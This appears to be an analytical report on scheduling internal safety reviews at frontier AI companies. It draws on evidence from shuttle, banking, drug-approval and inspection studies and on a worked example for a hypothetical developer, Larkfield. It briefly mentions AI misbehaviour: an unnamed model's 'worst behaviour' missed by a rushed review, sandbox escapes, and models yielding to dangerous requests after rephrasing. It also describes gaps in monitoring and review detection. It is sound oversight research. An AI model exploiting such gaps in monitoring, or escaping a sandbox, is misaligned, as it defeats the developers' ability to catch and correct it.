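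Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that weaknesses persist when audits are too rare, while very frequent audits are expensive and cause "assurance fatigue". They expect evidence about a model to go out of date quickly and evidence about a company's governance to last much longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise proposes setting the interval for each item by how fast it changes. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three new models between annual audits.

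A company's promises about frequency can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for evaluation frequency. The company had said it would test more often if AI progress eroded its "safety buffer", but did not define the buffer. The paper also criticised waiting for a noticeable jump in capability, since a model could exceed what the protections can handle before anyone noticed the jump. These papers make sensible arguments about timing, but nobody has yet measured what reviews on different timetables find.

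### The Columbia meetings

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Mission Management Team, a review body for the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, met five times in 16 days, although NASA's rules called for a meeting every day. The meetings were on 17, 21, 24, 27 and 31 January 2003, according to the board's text as reproduced by Spaceflight Now. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch on 16 January, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew.

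More meetings might have helped early in Columbia's flight. Engineers saw the strike on film on 17 January and some worked through the holiday weekend, but the team did not meet again until the 21st. Daily meetings would have given them three more chances to explain why they wanted pictures of the wing. On 22 January, between meetings, managers cancelled NASA's request for military images within 90 minutes, and the engineers took this as a final refusal. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been conceivable if managers had recognised the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January.

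Against this, managers knew about the strike at the meetings they did hold. On 21 January the team discussed surplus weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before it got to the strike, and the chair thought there was little anyone could do about damage. On the 24th the team heard that the strike was not a threat to the flight, and hardly discussed the assumptions behind that conclusion. On the 31st the strike got a brief comment. Managers also expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when engineers would normally have to show that it was safe. Another 11 meetings run the same way could easily have reached the same conclusion.

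One of the board's 29 findings about decisions during the flight concerns the frequency of meetings. Most of the others concern poor communication, weak analysis and managers who did not ask questions. The board recommended training the team on simulated emergencies. It did not need to recommend daily meetings, because NASA already required them and managers had not followed the rule.

Managers were also under pressure to meet NASA's fixed launch date of 19 February 2004 for a section of the International Space Station, and headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to it. The board concluded that this date may have subtly influenced how managers handled the foam strike. Nobody can tell how much each of these failures contributed, because Columbia was a single accident and there was no comparable flight on which the team met daily.

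### When trouble causes the meetings

Research on company boards covers many more cases. An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts, and a restatement is a correction to accounts already published. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, compared 88 American companies that restated their annual results between 1991 and 1999 with 88 similar companies that did not. Restatements were less common where the committee was independent and met at least four times a year. Lin, Li and Yang (2006), in *The Effect of Audit Committee Performance on Earnings Quality*, found no significant link between restatements and how active the committee was.

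Restatement counts are hard to interpret because a company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error. A low count could reflect few errors or few people looking, and a diligent committee that uncovers an old mistake raises it. Counts of safety problems at AI companies are ambiguous in the same way. A developer that reports 20 safety problems in a year may have worse models or better reviewers than one that reports five.

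The other difficulty is reverse causation, in which trouble leads to more meetings and so makes the meetings look harmful. Vafeas (1999), in *Board Meeting Frequency and Firm Performance*, studied 307 American companies from 1990 to 1994 and found that the market valued companies less if their boards met more often. Much of this was because boards met more often after their share price fell. Operating performance improved after years of unusually frequent meetings.

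Suppose 20 of 100 review bodies learn of a serious problem in March and meet 12 times that year, while the other 80 have no such problem and meet four times. Even if the extra meetings halve the damage, the annual totals would still show all the damage at the companies whose reviewers met most often.

The opposite error is also possible. A careful company may hold frequent reviews and also hire good engineers, test thoroughly and listen to complaints. Its good record would make the meetings look more useful than they are. Researchers can reduce the first error by counting only the meetings held before a problem came to light, but committees often suspect trouble before they can identify it. Researchers can reduce the second by comparing similar companies, as Abbott, Parker and Peters did, though a company's size and industry are weak guides to how careful it is.

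These problems would affect any attempt to judge OpenAI by how often its Safety Advisory Group meets. If OpenAI published a meeting count that rose sharply in August and September 2026, outsiders would learn that the summer had been difficult, but not whether the group had found any safety problems.

### Inspections set by rule or by lottery

Reverse causation is much less of a problem when a rule or a lottery decides who gets inspected, because trouble then has little influence on the timing. American bank examiners, for example, must visit most banks every 12 months but can leave 18 months between visits to small banks in good condition. Rezende and Wu (2014), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared banks just above the size limit with banks just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. The banks examined more often were more profitable, mainly because they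 lost less on bad loans.

This is probably the best available evidence that frequency itself matters, but it covers only healthy banks near one size limit, and it measures how the banks performed rather than how many problems the examiners found. Part of the benefit may have come from bankers lending more carefully because they expected another visit soon.

In 1983 a regional supervisor of American savings and loan associations lost many of its staff when it moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, which unintentionally reduced its examinations. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the lenders under this supervisor then took more risks and had more costly failures than lenders elsewhere. Because the supervisor lost experienced people, the study cannot fully separate the effect of fewer examinations from the effect of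 any drop in their quality.

Two studies of banks come closer to what reviewers learn from a visit. Passalacqua and colleagues (2021), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, found that Italian banks reclassified more of their loans as bad after an unexpected inspection. These loans were presumably bad already, and the inspection brought them into the accounts. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, estimated that the private information from an American bank examination remained useful for 18 months to three years, and for less time if the bank was in financial difficulty.

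*Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), an earlier American study, found that an examiner's rating had a much shorter useful life. Once a rating was more than about six months old, a statistical model using the bank's own financial reports usually predicted its survival better. The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since an old rating can still add information to the public figures even when it is a worse guide than they are.

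California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random among employers in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these inspected employers with 409 that were eligible but not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected employers relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

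The study compares one inspection with none, so it cannot show whether a second visit in the same year would have had any further effect. It also measures injuries rather than hazards found. Injuries matter more to workers, but they are a less direct measure of how well the inspectors looked.

A later American study suggests that choosing the right workplaces to inspect can matter as much as the number of visits. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal programme that also chose some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. They estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many if it had inspected the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most injuries.

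Only one of these experiments deliberately raised the frequency of inspection. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes how an Indian environmental regulator, working with the researchers, doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. Those factories only slightly improved their compliance with pollution rules. The extra inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself, because inspectors already had a fair idea of where the worst offenders were.

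### Deadlines and time per case

Drug approval is the best-known field in which researchers have linked deadlines to safety problems. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on applications by set dates. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months in 1997 and kept the six-month review for priority drugs. Critics had complained that the fees made the agency too dependent on the companies.

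Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied FDA approvals of new drugs from 1950 to 2004 (New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008). After the FDA began reviewing drugs under deadlines, its decisions bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very uncertain (95% interval 1.3 to 27.8) because companies seldom withdraw a drug.

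The FDA disputed the study almost at once, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported, and identified errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter accepted there had been mistakes but said the FDA's own records contained errors too. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a prominent safety warning, compared with about 5% for other drugs.

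Fifteen per cent of 88 is only 13 drugs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 24%. The dispute over the records mattered so much because reclassifying a few approval dates could change the result noticeably.

A second objection is that difficult cases may collect near the deadline whether or not anyone feels rushed, because reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early. The difficult drugs might have caused more trouble even with another six months of review, in which case the deadline would not have made them riskier.

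In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion late in a review. This is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but the FDA did not assign deadlines at random, and hard cases may account for some of it.

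Patent examination provides somewhat cleaner evidence on the effect of time per case. American patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through their promotions. After their hours fell, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, raised fewer objections and granted more patents, even though their added experience might be expected to reduce the time they needed. Approval takes less effort than a well-supported refusal, so a shortage of time pushes examiners towards approving.

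*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that food-safety inspectors reported fewer violations later in their working day and when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. The kitchens were presumably no cleaner in those cases. A safety committee that reviews its hardest model last on a long agenda may likewise find fewer problems.

### What carries over to AI release review

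These studies vary the number of reviews, the time reviewers spend on each, and the deadline pressure, often together.

| Evidence | Number of reviews | Time for each review | Deadline pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fell from four rounds a year to two | Meant to rise | Eased |
| Columbia | Five meetings in 16 days, when rules required one a day | Little discussion of the foam strike | Strong, from the space station schedule |
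| Audit committees | Varied between companies | Not measured | Not measured |
| American bank examinations | Every 12 or 18 months | Not measured | None apparent |
| California workplaces | One random inspection or none | Not measured | None apparent |
| Indian factories | Doubled for one group | Not measured | None apparent |
| Drug approvals | One review per application | Limited by the deadline | Strong near the deadline |
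| Patent examiners | Not the subject of the study | Fell on promotion | Constant, from targets for output |

Most of these studies leave out the time spent on each review, but when staff hours are fixed, more frequent reviews have to be shorter. A group that can spare 240 hours a year can hold 12 reviews of 20 hours or 24 reviews of 10. If the shorter reviews lead members to search less and approve more, as happened with the patent examiners, doubling the frequency could reduce the number of problems found.

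The finding from bank studies that applies best to AI is that evidence goes out of date. Bank examiners' ratings lost much of their value within months or a few years, even though a bank's loans change slowly compared with a frontier model. Anthropic's two latest public releases came 48 days apart, so even a careful assessment of the earlier model would soon have been a poor guide to what staff and customers were using. The bank studies cannot show how often AI companies should hold reviews, but they suggest that a company could estimate this by checking how often a review's conclusions still hold one month or three months later.

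The evidence on time per case probably applies to AI review too. Like patent examiners, AI reviewers read a technical document, look for something the applicant left out, and have to justify a refusal. Their work is arguably harder, because a patent examiner can search past inventions while an AI reviewer may be looking for behaviour that nobody has seen before. The 24-hour review that missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour also suggests that reviewers find less when they have little time. Automated tests weaken the comparison, since a company can run more of them without using more of its reviewers' time.

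The drug studies are a guide to the direction of the effect in AI review, but not to its size. Launch dates create a similar incentive to settle doubts in favour of going ahead, and AI reviewers may feel it more than FDA staff because they work for the company selling the product. But there is no good basis for assuming that a rushed AI release is three times as likely to have a serious problem, because that ratio came from 88 drugs and disputed records, and AI companies have never kept comparable figures. A deadline that reviewers set for themselves and can extend is also quite different from a launch date that other people have already announced.

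The inspection lotteries are relevant to checks inside companies between releases. An outside assessor could arrive unannounced to check whether staff use a new model only in approved ways or whether someone reads the monitoring alerts. A release review cannot be a surprise, because the product team asked for it. In the Indian experiment, however, random visits did worse at finding extreme offenders than visits by inspectors who knew where to look. A company would probably do best to keep some checks random, so that staff cannot predict them, and direct the rest to areas where incidents or test results look worrying.

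Of the findings from other fields, those about the number of meetings are the least applicable to AI companies. The studies of audit committees reach conflicting results, and Columbia's managers knew the crucial fact from the second day of the flight. OpenAI likewise knew about its testers' doubts before it released the GPT-4o update. In such cases, another meeting helps only if someone there is willing to act on what the group already knows.

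On this evidence, Anthropic's decision to lengthen its testing interval in 2024 was only partly justified. It gave staff more time for each round, which the patent and drug studies support, but it also meant results could become twice as old before they were replaced. Starting each quarterly round a few weeks earlier might have given staff the extra time without letting results get that old, provided Anthropic had enough testers to run overlapping rounds.

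## A worked example of a review schedule

A developer can estimate how often to hold scheduled reviews from four numbers: how often safety problems arise, how much harm each does per day, what a review costs, and how likely one review is to find a problem that is present. No AI company has published these numbers, so this example uses illustrative inputs for a hypothetical developer called Larkfield. The formulas come from engineering, where people use them to decide how often to check equipment that can fail unnoticed, such as a standby generator.

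### How long a problem stays hidden

Suppose reviews take place every T days and each finds a given problem with probability p. The problem can start at any point between two reviews, so on average it waits T/2 days for the next one. Finding it takes 1/p reviews on average, or five if p is 0.2. Every review after the first adds another T days, and there are 1/p − 1 of those:

average delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

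If a problem arises at a random time between meetings, a body that meets every 30 days and has a 20% chance of finding it at each meeting takes 30 × 4.5 = 135 days on average to find it. A body that meets every 90 days and has a 50% chance at each meeting also takes 90 × 1.5 = 135 days. The monthly body meets three times as often but finds problems no sooner on average. After 360 days, about 7% of problems would still be hidden under the monthly schedule and 6% under the quarterly one.

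The T/2 in the formula assumes that problems are equally likely to start at any time. *New approximate solutions per unit of time for periodically checked systems* (Rodrigues Dias, 2006) shows that the average wait can be longer or shorter, depending on how the risk of failure changes over time. At an AI company it is probably longer, because staff tend to make changes just after reviewers approve them. If a problem starts the day after a review, it waits almost the full T days for the next one, so the average delay for such problems is about T/p. With fortnightly reviews and p = 0.5, that is about 28 days instead of 21.

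The same formula applies to Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are three to six months apart. If each report had a 50% chance of exposing a problem and nothing else could expose it, the average delay would be about four and a half to nine months. Anthropic has other checks, so its real delays should be shorter.

### The cheapest interval

Frequent reviews cost money, and infrequent ones leave problems in place for longer. Let c be the cost of one review, r the number of new problems per day, and h the harm that each does per day until someone finds it. If staff fix a problem as soon as they find it, the average cost per day is:

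cost per day = c/T + r h T(1/p − 1/2)

The review cost falls as T grows and the harm rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

best T = √( c / (r h (1/p − 1/2)) )

Suppose a review costs $60,000, a new problem arises every 60 days and does $20,000 of harm a day, and p is 0.5. Then r h (1/p − 1/2) is $500, and the best interval between reviews is the square root of 120, or about 11 days.

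| Days between reviews | Reviews, per day | Harm, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $8,600 | $3,500 | $12,100 |
| 11 | $5,500 | $5,500 | $11,000 |
| 14 | $4,300 | $7,000 | $11,300 |
| 30 | $2,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| 90 | $700 | $45,000 | $45,700 |

Meeting every 14 days costs only about 3% more than meeting every 11, so a company can choose a convenient interval near the best one. Rodrigues Dias found a similarly small effect with perfect inspections, where in one case an interval 13.6% too long raised the total cost by only 0.6%. A developer therefore rarely needs the exact methods in papers such as *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections*, which allow for tests that miss faults and take time to run. However, an interval about three times too long costs much more, as the 30-day row shows.

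If reviews never missed anything, p would be 1 and the formula would become √(2c/(r h)), which gives 19 days here. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives this version and points out that it has the same form as a classic formula for how often a shop should reorder its stock.

The square root reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If the harm were four times as large, the best interval would halve. If it were 100 times as large, at $2 million a day, the interval would shrink to about one day. Harm of $2 million a day could represent a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a $20 billion disaster. No committee can usefully hold a $60,000 review every day, so a company facing that level of risk needs continuous monitoring and staff who can stop a model without calling a meeting.

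The chance of a problem also changes over time, so the textbook chapter makes the frequency of checks proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If problems are four times as common in the month after a new model enters internal use, reviewers should meet twice as often during that month.

#### When a review is too weak to be worth holding

As p falls, the formula gives a shorter interval between reviews, about four days at p = 0.1. This result is misleading if the reviews are very weak, because the formula assumes that a problem continues until a review finds it.

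In practice, monitoring, staff or users may eventually expose a hidden problem without a review. Suppose this takes another 60 days on average, however long the problem has already lasted. One problem arises every 60 days, so without reviews there would be one hidden problem at any time, on average. A review that found it would prevent an average of 60 more days of harm, or $1.2 million. A $60,000 review would be worth holding only if it had more than a 5% chance of finding the problem.

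Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, similarly show that if inspections of machinery are poor enough, the cheapest policy is not to inspect at all. They also warn that people who know their inspections miss faults may inspect more often, which produces more false alarms. In their model, a false alarm can lead to replacing a good part with a worse one. An AI company runs a comparable risk if it hurriedly retrains a sound model after a false alarm.

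The cost of a review should therefore include false alarms. If one review in ten wrongly delays a product, and each delay costs $300,000, false alarms add an average of $30,000 per review. This brings the effective cost of a review to $90,000 and raises the best interval from 11 days to about 13.

### More meetings with the same staff

So far, p has stayed the same however often reviewers meet. With a fixed staff, though, more frequent reviews are shorter, which should lower p. Suppose every hour of searching has the same small chance of exposing a given problem. Then a review that uses all the staff time available since the previous one finds the problem with probability:

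p = 1 − exp(−kT)

Here k measures how much searching the staff can do per day. With k = 0.02, one day's work has about a 2% chance of finding a given problem. A quarterly review draws on 90 days' work and has an 83% chance of finding it, while a weekly review has a 13% chance.

The middle column of delays below uses this formula. The last column assumes that preparing each review takes three days of the staff's searching time, for instance to collect records, set up tests and brief members.

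| Reviews | Average delay with no preparation | Average delay with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 63 days | 64 days |
| Monthly | 51 days | 57 days |
| Weekly | 50 days | 88 days |

Without preparation time, moving from quarterly to monthly reviews shortens the delay by about 12 days, and moving from monthly to weekly shortens it by only one more day. However often the staff meet, the delay cannot fall below 1/k, or 50 days. Reducing that minimum requires more staff or better tests.

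When preparation time is counted, weekly reviews are the worst of the three schedules. Any interval between about four and seven weeks does roughly equally well. *Increasing the probability of fault detection* suggests a remedy from industrial maintenance: set up an inspection once, then repeat only the part that finds faults. An AI company could do this by keeping its test environments running between reviews, so reviewers start with fresh results.

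A cheaper test can be a better choice than a more sophisticated one. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of finding a plant disease in British rhododendrons. A portable test could detect an infection after about 3 days, while an inspector looking for symptoms needed 14. But the portable test cost £16 per shrub and caught 53% of infected samples, while the inspector cost £10 and caught 65%. Detecting an outbreak equally early cost 1.9 times as much with the portable test. The result would reverse for a disease that spread fast enough, so a company should reserve its expensive studies for dangers that could grow quickly.

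### Three reviews before a release

Suppose a model goes through three reviews before release, and each has a 50% chance of finding any given serious problem. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they find 87.5% of serious problems on average. If the second and third reviews repeat the first one's test on the same evidence, they find nothing new, and the total stays at 50%.

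Suppose 30% of models have a serious problem when they reach the first review. If three independent reviews find nothing, the chance that a model still has one is about 5%, compared with about 18% if three runs of the same test find nothing.

Real reviews fall somewhere in between, and industrial safety records show how to estimate where. In *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) studied a fire-prevention system whose oxygen sensors were given a quick check every three months and a full test once a year. In an example of 24 sensors over four years, the quick checks found 16 failures and the full tests found 35.

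The three quick checks each year could catch only failures from the first nine months. If failures arise evenly through the year, about 38 of the 51 arose in those months, and the quick checks caught 16 of them, or 42%. The other 58% were of kinds that a quick check cannot detect, so weekly quick checks would not have found them.

The same limit applies if a company's tests cannot detect 40% of a model's possible problems. A review that finds five in six of the detectable problems has a 50% chance of finding any given problem. Three such reviews raise that chance to just under 60%, and no number of repeats can raise it above 60%.

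Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's November 2026 warning that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first and then give in after the user has rephrased it several times, which running 10,000 more single prompts would not show.

Brissaud and colleagues also found that uneven spacing can help. Moving the quick checks from months 3, 6 and 9 to roughly months 5, 8 and 10 reduced the average chance of system failure by about 10% at no extra cost. The gain depends on redundancy. The system fails only when five of its six sensors have failed, which is very unlikely soon after a full test. The result may carry over to an AI company whose safeguards would all have to fail before anyone came to harm. If one hidden problem can cause harm on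 its own, evenly spaced checks work better.

### Larkfield's schedule

Larkfield trains and releases four frontier models a year and makes several smaller updates each month. Its costs and risks are the same as in the 11-day example. Its review body meets every 14 days, because a fortnightly schedule is easy to keep and costs only slightly more than meeting at the best interval. At p = 0.5, the average delay is 21 days.

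The company holds an additional review before it does any of the following:

- starts a training run larger than the last one reviewed
- moves a new model out of the sandbox and into internal use
- releases a model outside the company

Some changes wait for the next fortnightly meeting before they take effect. These include any update that scores ten percentage points higher on a danger test than the last fully reviewed version, any update to a model within ten points of a warning level, and any change to a safeguard or to the tools a model can use. The wait is at most two weeks, so a team has little reason to describe a change as minor to avoid it.

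An urgent review takes place within 24 hours of any sandbox escape, any credible report that a safeguard has failed, or any top-priority alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes.

| Review | When | Members needed, of seven | Staff hours each time | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing review | Every 14 days | 4 | 300 | 7,800 |
| Start of training | Four times a year | 4 | 100 | 400 |
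| Internal use | Four times a year | 5 | 200 | 800 |
| Release | Four times a year | 5 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Deep study | Every quarter | 5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Urgent review | About six times a year | 3 | 100 | 600 |

At $200 an hour, a standing review costs $60,000, the figure used in the formula. The full schedule takes 14,000 hours a year, or about eight people working full-time. Larkfield assigns eleven, which leaves about a quarter of their time free so that cases don't have to wait when several arrive together. Most of the hours go to testers who prepare evidence. Each of the review body's seven members spends about 400 hours a year on reviews, roughly a quarter of a full-time job, so the company cannot fill the body with executives who have little time to prepare.

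Larkfield's reviewers assess each model at least three times before release, using different evidence each time. For the internal-use review, the alignment team tests the model in a sandbox. During internal use, a standing review covers records of the model's work for staff. For the release review, outside experts attack the model and give it long tasks. A different reviewer leads each review and writes down a first opinion before reading the earlier conclusions.

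Internal use lasts at least 30 days. If staff run 1,000 sessions a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has a 95% chance of appearing in that time. If the monitors recognise the fault only half the time, the chance that anyone notices it falls to 78%. The company therefore counts sessions as well as days, and extends the period if staff use the model less than expected.

The quarterly deep study is Larkfield's equivalent of the full sensor test. Reviewers pick one model at random and one that worries them, and people from outside the testing team design new tests for both. Larkfield never shortens a deep study to make room for a release.

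#### The quorum

A release review needs five of the seven members. If each member is available 85% of the time, five or more will be present at about 93% of meetings. If the quorum were six, almost three meetings in ten would fall short, and the company would soon waive the rule under launch pressure. The five must include the head of security or a named deputy, and at least two people who do not report to anyone responsible for the model. Anyone who helped to build the model can answer questions but does not count towards the quorum.

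An urgent review needs only three members, because its first task is usually to confirm a pause that has already begun. Restarting the work also needs three members, and the person who caused the incident cannot be one of them.

### Who may postpone a release

Any two members of Larkfield's review body can postpone a release once, by up to ten working days. They have to write down what they want to find out in that time. The chief executive or the board's oversight committee can postpone a release for as long as they like.

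If most members advise against a release, the chief executive can still go ahead, but must first give the oversight committee written reasons. The committee then has three working days to stop the release. If the review body does not reach a view within ten working days of receiving the evidence, the committee decides. Larkfield's chief executive therefore has less freedom than OpenAI's.

Two members should not use their power to delay a release at every opportunity. Suppose a ten-day delay costs $2 million and a serious problem that reaches the public costs $50 million. The delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 4% chance of finding such a problem. After three clean independent reviews, a new test with p = 0.5 has only about a 2.5% chance of finding one. If the earlier reviews all relied on the same test, the chance is about 9%. Whether anyone has examined the model in a different way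 therefore matters much more than how many reviews it has passed.

Larkfield's duty engineer can pause a model's training or internal use immediately, without a vote, under a rule modelled on OpenAI's. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its systems raising a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. A dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour, even if everyone follows the rule. Larkfield lets the engineer act sooner and does not penalise anyone for a false alarm.

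### Records that would reveal a failing schedule

Larkfield's calculations depend on guesses, so it records what happens and compares the results with them.

| Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| When each problem began and when someone found it | The average delay is well above 21 days |
| Who or what found each problem | Reviewers find a falling share |
| Which tests each review relied on | Later reviews rerun old tests and find nothing new |
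| Hours spent by each member, and when they first saw the evidence | Hours per case fall, or evidence arrives the day before a meeting |
| Late, cancelled or inquorate meetings | They cluster around launches |
| Postponements, overrides and false alarms, with their outcomes | Many releases pass without a postponement, or overrides often turn out badly |
| Updates that skipped review | Later tests show that some should have set off a review |

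Staff can date the start of a problem by running the test that exposed it on saved copies of earlier versions. They can then use the delay formula to estimate the chance that a review catches a problem, p = 1/(D/T + 1/2), where D is the average delay and T is the time between reviews. If Larkfield's problems take an average of 60 days to find instead of 21, p is about 0.21, less than half of what the company assumed. The true value is probably even lower, because the average leaves out problems that nobody has found.

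A single late meeting matters little. Anthropic's testing round ran three days late once in 2024, and even if reviews ran that late every quarter, they would add only four or five days to a 135-day delay. Repeated lateness before launches is a much worse sign, because it suggests that the schedule slips when reviewers have the most to examine.

For each problem, Larkfield also records how it was found. OpenAI lists several ways it can learn of safety incidents, including automated monitoring, staff reports, user complaints, and notice from regulators or the press. If reviewers found six of ten problems, then only two of the next ten, with users finding five of that second ten, the reviews are getting weaker or the models are developing new kinds of problems. Either would justify a deep study before the next release.

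Larkfield also plants problems to see whether reviewers find them. Its staff might train a small flaw into a test model, or remove an important result from a report. Kumari reports that OpenAI similarly tests its monitoring against recorded and simulated incidents. If reviewers find 10 of 20 planted problems, the estimate of p is 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. A year of such tests can reveal a very poor review body but cannot distinguish a fair one from a good one. Planted problems are also easier to find than real ones if the people who plant them think like the reviewers.

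Two groups separately review the same evidence once a quarter. Suppose one group finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first group found 6 of the second group's 10, which suggests that it catches about 60% of problems. If its 12 problems are about 60% of the total, there would be about 20 in all. The groups found 16 between them, so about four remain. If both groups tend to miss the same problems, their lists will overlap more and the real number remaining will be higher than this estimate.

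Larkfield can learn very little from a year without a postponement. If 30% of its models had a serious problem and reviews caught 87.5% of those, it should postpone about a quarter of its releases, but there would still be a 30% chance that it postponed none of the four in a year. The chance of postponing none of 12 would be under 3%, so three years without a postponement would mean that Larkfield's models were much safer than it had assumed or that its reviews were much worse.

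An average delay can also hide slow responses to urgent problems. *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, a paper on disease monitoring, calculates the chance of early detection by multiplying three probabilities: that the monitoring covers the affected case, that someone examines the case in time, and that the test works. Suppose Larkfield's reviews cover 80% of its systems and it wants to find problems within seven days. Fortnightly reviews would be soon enough for only half of the problems. If a review detects a problem with probability p = 0.5, the chance of finding it in time is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Weekly reviews of the same quality would double this to 40%. Keeping the fortnightly schedule but covering every system would raise it to only 25%, though that might cost much less.
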